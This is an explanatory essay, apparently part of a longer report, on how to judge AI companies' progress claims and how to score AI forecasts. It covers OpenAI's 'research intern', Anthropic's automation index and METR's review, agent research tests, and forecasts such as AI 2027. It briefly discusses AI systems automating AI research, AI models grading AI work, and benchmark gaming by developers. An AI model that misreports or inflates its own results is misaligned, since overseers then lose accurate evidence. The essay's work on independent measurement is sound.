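| 9. Prediction | no | no | no | no | partly: new test questions | partly: scores on other tests |

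## How should an AI project's claim of progress be judged?

Many claims of progress are about a whole project, as when a company announces that it has reached a goal or a research group reports that its approach is working. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the project set out to do, what it cost and how much of the work people still did. Benchmarks provide little of this information because they test systems, not projects. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they measure a lot of what AI systems can do but not how much those systems speed up AI development, and measuring that speedup takes evidence from inside the companies.

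### A roadmap, a census and a readiness scale

Sam Adams and eleven co-authors tried to chart the whole field in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which grew out of a 2009 workshop. They listed areas in which a system would need competence, such as perception, memory, planning and social interaction, and used a child's development into an adult as a rough path for progress. They also proposed scenarios for testing a system along that path. In one, the system learns to play a wide range of unfamiliar video games. In others, it goes through preschool or school lessons, or reads a text and answers questions about it. In a scenario credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an ordinary home it has never seen and works out how to make coffee.

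The group wanted a roadmap but produced a landscape, because its members favoured different approaches and could not agree on one route. A team working on robots might reach the coffee test before the school lessons, while a team working on language would probably do the reverse. The scenarios give both teams goals, but no measure of the distance between milestones and no way to record what a team spent or how much its engineers contributed to a pass.

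The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum, identified 72 active projects in 37 countries. It recorded each project's type of institution, size, stated goals, military connections and work on safety, and whether it published its code. A government could use the survey to find out who is trying to build AGI and why, but not which projects were advancing, because it did not grade their technical progress.

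Technology readiness levels, a scale NASA developed in the 1970s, grade progress. The scale now runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a finished system has been shown to work in real use. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo applied it to AI in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (2021). A single grade for something like "self-driving vehicles" would mean little, so they plotted readiness against generality. A driverless train on its own track, for example, would be at level 9, while a car that can drive anywhere in any weather would be several levels lower. If readiness drops steeply as the range of tasks widens, success with a narrow product is a poor guide to how close a general one is.

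This is the most useful of the three attempts for judging a claim, because it forces people to state how general a system is before they say how finished it is. But the grades rest on expert judgement and leave out cost. They also show how far a technology has progressed but not how fast, and moving from level 6 to level 7 might take one year or thirty.

### What a record should hold

A record of any AI effort should include seven items: the exact claim, the range of tasks, what people supplied, the resources used, the milestones fixed in advance, the known obstacles, and who checked. The three attempts cover parts of this list, but none covers all of it.

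The exact claim matters because a company can describe the same system as an assistant, an intern or a researcher. The range of tasks has to include the failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain the danger with AI-written papers. A developer can submit many of them to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of getting through, twenty submissions give

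1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

as the chance of at least one acceptance. Reviewing is erratic enough for this to be a real concern. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Roitblat's list of human contributions is a good start for recording what people supplied, but the record also needs to include the help they gave while the system was working. Milestones have to be set in advance because otherwise a team can pick whatever its system turned out to do well. For a research approach with few results so far, such as LeCun's, these milestones and known obstacles will be more informative than any current score. As for who checked the results, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that evidence on the automation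 of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Progress per unit of resources

A larger budget and a better method can produce the same improvement, but they have different implications for the future. Suppose a company's new model performs as well as the old method would have done with 30 times its predecessor's training compute. If the company actually used ten times as much, then

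gain from better methods = 30 / 10 = 3

and, measured in multiplications, about two-thirds of the improvement came from spending. A company that has gone from a $1 billion training run to a $10 billion one may manage $100 billion, but it can't keep multiplying by ten for long. Better methods have no such obvious ceiling, although they may get harder to find. Someone who extends the combined trend without knowing the split may therefore expect progress to continue after the money has run out.

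Computation is only one of the resources an AI project uses. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* points to work by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues on indicators other than performance. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018) lists resources that developers often leave out, including data, expert knowledge, human oversight and development time. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count a system as an advance if it offers a combination of performance and resource use that no earlier system did. By this standard, matching last year's score with a tenth of the human supervision is progress, even though a leaderboard would show no change.

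*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research by the capital share of research spending, meaning the share spent on things like computers rather than staff. If AI is replacing researchers' work, that share should rise. It would also rise if chips became scarcer and more expensive, so it should be read alongside other measures.

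### Why a milestone may say little about the distance left

In his 1965 report, Dreyfus joked that the first man to climb a tree could have claimed tangible progress towards the moon. The climber does get closer, but climbing is the wrong method for getting there. Similarly, Deep Blue reached a milestone that many researchers had expected to reveal the core of human intelligence, but its method turned out not to lead to such intelligence.

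Milestones can also understate progress. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the 2012 roadmap, has argued that general intelligence may depend on several abilities working closely together. A system with most of them might then fail a milestone until the last one is in place, while a narrow program built for the test passes it despite being a dead end. The argument is hard to test, though, and any project with poor results could use it as an excuse.

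A large improvement on a benchmark can speed up research much less than the score suggests. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code and running experiments and 20 spent choosing questions and judging results. If AI makes the 80 hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast. If AI then makes that same part another ten times faster, the project takes 20.8 hours, which is only 4.8 times as fast as at the start. The second improvement would be just as impressive on a coding benchmark, but it doesn't shorten the 20 hours of choosing questions and judging results, which now make up almost the whole project.

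### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The account below is based on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), except for the history of the deadline.

| Item | Entry for OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | a system that does "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, some of them long enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days |
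| Range of tasks | all phases of research, with code the largest category in January and big increases in technical help and monitoring; very little high-level planning |
| What people supplied | research priorities, judgements about ideas and results, and decisions to scale, pause or deploy; at least one intervention in over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks |
| Resources used | over $600 of AI use a day for the median researcher, and over $7,000 for the heaviest-using tenth |
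| Milestones fixed in advance | name and deadline in October 2025, length of task by March 2026; no required success rate or limit on human help |
| Known obstacles | human steering, computing power, the tasks that are hardest to automate, and safety |
| Who checked | OpenAI, partly with an AI classifier |

OpenAI deserves credit for naming the goal in advance. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that Altman set the September deadline in October 2025, along with a March 2028 deadline for a full "automated AI researcher". Before the September deadline, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, also described the size of the target as tasks that would take a person a few days. In March, however, the goal was an "autonomous" intern, while the September definition has it working under human direction. That may be only a change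 of wording, but without a pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell whether the standard changed.

The figure on interventions is the most informative in the announcement, but it leaves a lot open. It covers tasks of four to eight hours, while the claim extends to tasks of a few days, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. It also counts an intervention in the same way whether someone typed a sentence or spent an afternoon. For the person who delegates a task, what matters is

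human time = briefing + interventions + checking + (chance of failure × time to do it over)

In a hypothetical example, a task takes a person eight hours without an agent. If briefing, interventions and checking take two hours, and the person has to redo the task the 30% of the time that the agent fails, the expected human time is 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 hours, a saving of 45%. With three more hours of interventions, the expected time rises to 7.4 hours and the saving almost disappears. OpenAI's figure is compatible with either case.

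OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. This measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. eWeek points out that the figure measures how much work people handed to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but so had OpenAI's computing power, and the company acknowledges that such figures are hard to interpret.

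The AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the success rates include only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. Those are probably the more clear-cut tasks, so the rates may overstate how often agents succeed in research as a whole. An outside group could check this by having researchers grade a random sample of all sessions, including the ones the classifier left out.

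As worded, the claim is credible, partly because it is modest. A system that does well-defined tasks with help is useful, but it falls well short of HLMI, which requires doing every task unaided. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the same weekend for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The company's leaders evidently take the trend seriously. But there is little basis in the record for estimating how far the intern is from the researcher promised for 2028, because the missing part is mostly planning and judgement, which agents hardly do yet.

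### Anthropic's automation index

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index that tries to cover all of the company's research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which is explained in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI has no part in a task. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as an AI system finding a problem, working out a solution, testing it and deploying it with nobody involved. In August 2026, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

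Sarma and colleagues proposed that planners should rethink any assumption of long timelines once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic had reached that threshold in August depends on which level of automation counts as substantial. It was about halfway there if the standard is level 4, but far past it if the standard is level 3.

Nor does 26% translate directly into speed. If the index measured shares of working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go

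1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the work on which people and Claude collaborate, so the headline figure may not even be the most important one.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Bias in the ratings would distort the trend mainly if it changed over time, for instance if employees began to describe their work differently in Slack as they grew used to delegating it. People could test for this by rating a random sample of tasks without knowing which month each came from. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let evaluators from several outside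 organisations monitor such figures, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

Outside review has already challenged this kind of evidence. In May, METR (2026) examined the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

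Even an accurate survey would not have settled the effect on progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a staff productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary gain at about fivefold, if productivity means how fast people get through their work. By that estimate, the observed gain was almost enough.

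### An independent test of AI research

Kirgis and colleagues avoided self-reports by giving AI agents real research questions and having specialists grade the answers. They took the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and separate credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as if it had been submitted to the conference.

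Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on the first question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the second tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example". Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent, although their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance. They responded to criticism by adding caveats, and neither started again.

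The engineering went much better. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The group was somewhat unsure about the research, with a median estimate of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

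In this study, Kirgis and colleagues provide a nearly complete record. They state the budgets, publish the collaborators' predictions and list every intervention: they fixed a software bug, gave the agents an extra 24 hours and asked for a clearer rewrite. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers, which could have made them harsher. But the papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections.

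Two questions are a very small sample. A rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, produced most of the same failures, although this agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. Neither run used the strongest systems of late 2026. The team could not fairly test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

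The rejections count against any suggestion that an intern of this kind is nearly a researcher, but they don't refute OpenAI's claim, which was about well-defined tasks under human direction. Kirgis and colleagues add that open-ended research may not be what limits AI companies, whose progress might come largely from improving known measures step by step. In that case, AI could greatly speed up development even if its papers were still rejected.

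### What METR found in November

METR's investigation of Anthropic supports that possibility. Infobae reports that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, but staff told METR that AI still contributed mainly by assisting research, not by working fully autonomously. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both companies' September announcements lacked this kind of evidence about resources. METR's conclusion makes better methods, and AI's help in finding them, a more plausible explanation.

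The estimate depended on models that the public could not see. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models since July, and including new ones raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times, the figure in one of Anthropic's technical reports, to 1.9 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate had not changed. Companies have a motive to exaggerate progress, which makes outside checks useful, but these checks can also find understatement. METR, an outside research group, compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

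The entry for obstacles is the weakest. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other developers a roadmap. His second reason is serious, and it means that a full public record may never be available for the efforts that matter most. The best substitute is then evaluators who can see everything but publish only their verdict, provided that the company is not alone in choosing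 them and does not edit their conclusions.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a milestone in advance, a threshold of "dramatic acceleration." Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis within weeks, including where it stands against that policy.

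## How can a forecast be assessed before AGI arrives?

The 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* lists the validation of partly unresolved forecasts among the field's highest priorities. People can already do some of that work by examining the reasoning behind a forecast and by scoring the same forecaster on events that happen sooner.

### A toolbox for examining the reasoning

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues assembled a set of tests for predictions about AI. The first step is to extract a claim that could turn out to be false, which is often weaker than the original argument sounded. For example, Bruce Edmonds argued from the mathematical "no free lunch" theorems that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A machine could still outperform every person in every situation that people will ever meet, so the argument doesn't rule out AGI and excludes almost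 nothing. Whoever extracts the claim has to avoid weakening a prediction they like or exaggerating one they dislike.

They then look for hidden assumptions. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, for instance, assumes that a real computer program would behave like an ideal logician who instantly sees everything that follows from its premises. People don't think like that, and a program might not either. Once the assumption is stated, the two sides can argue about it rather than about whether AI is possible. Varying a numerical model's inputs also helps, though it tests the model's robustness more than its accuracy.

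Extrapolated trends are harder to examine because they don't include causes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing them by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Hanson's model, which infers the date of an AI revolution from the timing of earlier leaps such as farming and industry, does badly on this test. A different climate could have confined early humans to a few regions and changed the date of farming. Industry might have started with the ancient Greeks, or much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. If the dates depended on accidents like these, the gaps between them are a poor guide to when the next leap will come.

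Moore's law does much better on this test. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to think of anything that would have broken it, as long as modern technological civilisation survived. The absence of a free market might have, since some people claim that Soviet computers did not follow the law. If so, the test has uncovered an unstated condition. Because the results depend on the tester's own view of history, they use the method to locate disagreements, not to rule models out.

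The last test is to weigh the forecaster's record while disregarding their fame. Because fame is hard to ignore, Armstrong and colleagues recommend imagining that the same prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking whether it seems more or less convincing.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast is a good case for these tests. Kokotajlo's simple version of the model put the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

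The milestone is hard to observe because no company has to choose between its software engineers and AI. The simple model gives predictions that are easier to check. If AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026, and the amount by which this speed multiplier exceeds 1 doubles every five months, engineers should be three times as fast by January 2027 and five times as fast by June 2027. A company that measured this carefully could find out long before 2028 if the forecast was wrong.

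The forecasters disclose several of their assumptions. The full model treats progress in training data as proportional to progress in algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make the date a little later. Halstead raises the more serious possibility that AI systems will improve faster at coding than at reasoning soundly and doing what people intend. Engineers would then have to spend more of their time checking the work, and the speed-up might stop doubling on schedule, which would break the trend the forecast depends on.

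The doubling time also depends on when a single model happens to be finished. The two surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the excess was doubling every two months. The second survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's long-term trend, and correcting for this gave about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months. With his other inputs unchanged, these three doubling times put the automated coder in spring 2027, November 2027 and May 2028. If Anthropic had finished that model a few months later, the surveys would probably have implied slower growth. Moore's law averaged the work of engineers across a whole industry, so it depended much less on any single product.

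Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster includes a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right and lists some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come. The record is impressive, but the praise comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. A more reliable verdict would need outsiders to check every prediction in the post, as the volunteers did with Kurzweil's.

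### The Brier score

When a forecaster gives probabilities, a simple formula can grade them. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two people forecast the same ten AI milestones, and seven of them happen. Their forecasts are graded by Brier score, where lower is better. The first person gives every milestone a 90% chance, scoring 0.01 on each of the seven that happen and 0.81 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.25. The second gives every milestone a 60% chance and averages 0.22. The first was right that most of the milestones would happen, but did no better than someone who answered 50% every time, because confident errors raise the score sharply.

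Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If an event's true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, because q(1 − q) is very small for events that are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to, and a forecaster could get an excellent score by choosing questions about such events.

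This problem is worse for counts of correct predictions. Benaich's annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Publishing all the misses is better practice than most commentators follow. But without a probability for each forecast, nobody can tell whether 48% is good, because the same rate would be remarkable if the forecasts were long shots and poor if they were near-certainties.

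### Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran one of the first systematic comparisons of AI forecasters, asking them to predict benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the actual result was in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Superforecasters from the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel later underestimated progress as well.

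A survey of 421 people about the end of 2025 had more mixed results. The website AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
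| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

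The median was very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the last error. The flaws that OpenAI found imply that honest work could score at most about 84%, so 88% was out of reach however good AI became at programming. Epoch had earlier doubted that flawed problems held scores down, because it estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

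Respondents' largest error was on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. The companies' combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed it would at most triple, which would have given $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, yet they still underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. Forecasters did worse on real-world effects, which are closer to what HLMI means than benchmark scores are. Epoch suspects this is partly because they had less good data to extrapolate.

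The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to measure skill. A company can also make a forecast impossible to score by changing its own documents, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion, the subject of a fourth question, from its framework.

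### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* described events month by month, so its forecasters could check it long before the date it predicted for superintelligence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They used 15 numerical predictions to calculate the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

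| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of about 65% depends on how they averaged the 15 predictions. Averaging within categories first gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less central. Their choice to average by category lowered their own score, so it wasn't self-serving.

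They also had to decide which prediction to grade. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a prediction as it was written at the time and ignoring later clarifications. By that rule, 0.66 is the right figure because it measures progress against the forecast that readers saw.

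The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up research. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mostly because the forecasters had come to think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. With that lower starting point, the score could be low even if AI's help then grew as fast as predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on pace. Some of these were easy to get right, such as the claim that companies would write documents setting out how their models should behave, which they were already doing when the scenario was published. Others were vague. One reader complained that the scenario described companies as updating their models "frequently" but didn't define the word. Another pointed out that, until something goes wrong, nobody can score a claim that a model is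 "aligned", meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in its scenario. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the group had also changed its method. It dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified, where scores had risen by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, no longer counted against the scenario. The group also admitted new misses. The scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026 and giving high priority to acquiring computing power, and the forecasters think they would have heard if this had happened. But the prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was nearly right.

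Kokotajlo used the result to project that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the same group calculated that progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The August figure averaged several indicators, while the November one relied on the speed of research at a single company. Judging whether the scenario is running early or late therefore requires deciding which figure to trust.

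Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions much more strictly than Kurzweil graded his, but outside graders would still be better. Several outsiders have graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also listed the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so readers can check the grading later.

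Outsiders can also check a model's inputs years before its final date. A retrospective on Cotra's biological anchors model, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, found that her assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close to what happened, but that algorithms improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she assumed. Over five years, the assumed rate would make training 3.7 times as efficient, and the actual rate would make it 243 times as efficient. Her figure came mainly from research on an image-recognition task that was already easy, and algorithms improved much faster on harder tasks. Waiting to see whether transformative AI arrived by 2050 would have taken decades longer and would not have shown which input was wrong.

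### What RAND proposes

Sarma and colleagues propose making this sort of checking routine. Independent researchers would rebuild influential models such as Cotra's and test which inputs matter most. Other teams would build competing models with different structures, to test whether forecasts agree because of the evidence or because of shared blind spots. "Red teams" would try to construct futures in which a forecast fails. A public comparison of each model's assumptions would help outsiders see why two models give different dates.

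They suggest scoring forecasts through frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Between 2011 and 2015, a tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, identified people and methods that were substantially better than the baseline. A similar tournament for AI could compare machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, and give more weight to whichever did best. Everyone would need to answer the same questions with the same resolution criteria, since changing the wording can move the median forecast by decades.

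They also want forecasts that depend on a decision. A government can't learn from a 40% chance of an automated coder by 2029 whether limiting computing power would make any difference. It would learn more from a forecast of, say, 25% with a limit and 50% without one. But such forecasts are harder to score, because only one of the two conditions comes true and the forecast for the other can't be scored. They can also mislead, because a government might impose limits only after seeing rapid progress. An automated coder could then be more likely in the years with limits, even if the limits slowed progress.

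Sarma and colleagues argue that the people who measure and forecast AI should be independent of the companies that build it. In 2025, Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a public leaderboard, but released a substantially different one. A forecast that depended on that leaderboard would have been scored using the wrong model. However, the companies hold much of the best evidence, including how many experiments their AI agents run and how often they fail. Sarma and colleagues therefore want companies to record such figures in a standard format now, so they can later share them securely with regulators or trusted evaluators.

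### Skill on short questions may not carry over

A forecaster might predict next year's benchmark scores very well and still be badly wrong about AGI. The 2025 survey gives some support to this, since its scores did not distinguish people who expected HLMI by 2030 from those who expected it later. Epoch's explanation is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they imply. Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress counts as progress towards AGI.

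The same doubt applies to forecasters with excellent records. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team selected for success on Metaculus and other platforms, estimated about a 28% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030, with a median of about 2043. Its record is a good reason to trust its forecasts of next year's events, but nobody has enough evidence to know how much that record should count for an event twenty years away.

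Choosing better questions would help more than improving how forecasts are averaged. Two forecasters with different outlooks could look for an event in the next two years that one considers likely and the other doesn't, such as AI systems completing month-long projects at ordinary firms with almost no supervision. If one gives it 80% and the other 10%, and it happens, the odds shift by a factor of eight towards the first forecaster's outlook. This tests the assumption on which they disagree, though it wouldn't prove the first forecaster's AGI date. If they can't find such an event, scoring cannot settle their dispute before AGI arrives.

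### A milestone can become a target

Forecasters know that developers train for well-known tests. Some people in the 2025 survey predicted high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies optimise for it, and Epoch notes that some employees' job is to raise that score. A forecaster could therefore predict the score correctly but learn little about AI's general ability. Companies may also have reasons not to report high scores. Many respondents thought that developers would avoid reporting them on Cybench, since skill at hacking could bring more scrutiny, and this is probably one reason their forecasts were too low.

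Forecasters can commit to predictions about a type of work and let an independent evaluator choose the tasks afterwards, so that developers can't train for those specific tasks. Developers can still concentrate on that type of work. Combining several indicators also makes the result harder to inflate, though harder to interpret. Revenue, for example, is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because customers have to pay, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

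### The machinery may come too late

Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues concede that most of their research agenda would not matter on the shortest timelines, because AGI would arrive first. If it arrived at the end of 2027, only about two rounds of six-month forecasting questions could be settled before then, and building a community of competing modellers would probably take longer. They argue that building forecasting infrastructure nobody ends up needing would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting it. This is a good reason to start, but the slower parts might still not be ready in time.

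Some of the work is much faster. A reader can apply the 2014 toolbox to a published forecast in an afternoon, and graders can already check older predictions whose dates have passed. AI may also speed up the scoring of new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters on subjects such as politics and finance. Sarma and colleagues cite an extrapolation in which the models match the superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Such models could answer thousands of short-range questions every month, though their skill might not carry over to AGI any better than a person's. Companies that expect AGI by 2028 could also publish quarterly forecasts of their own measurements for the next quarter.
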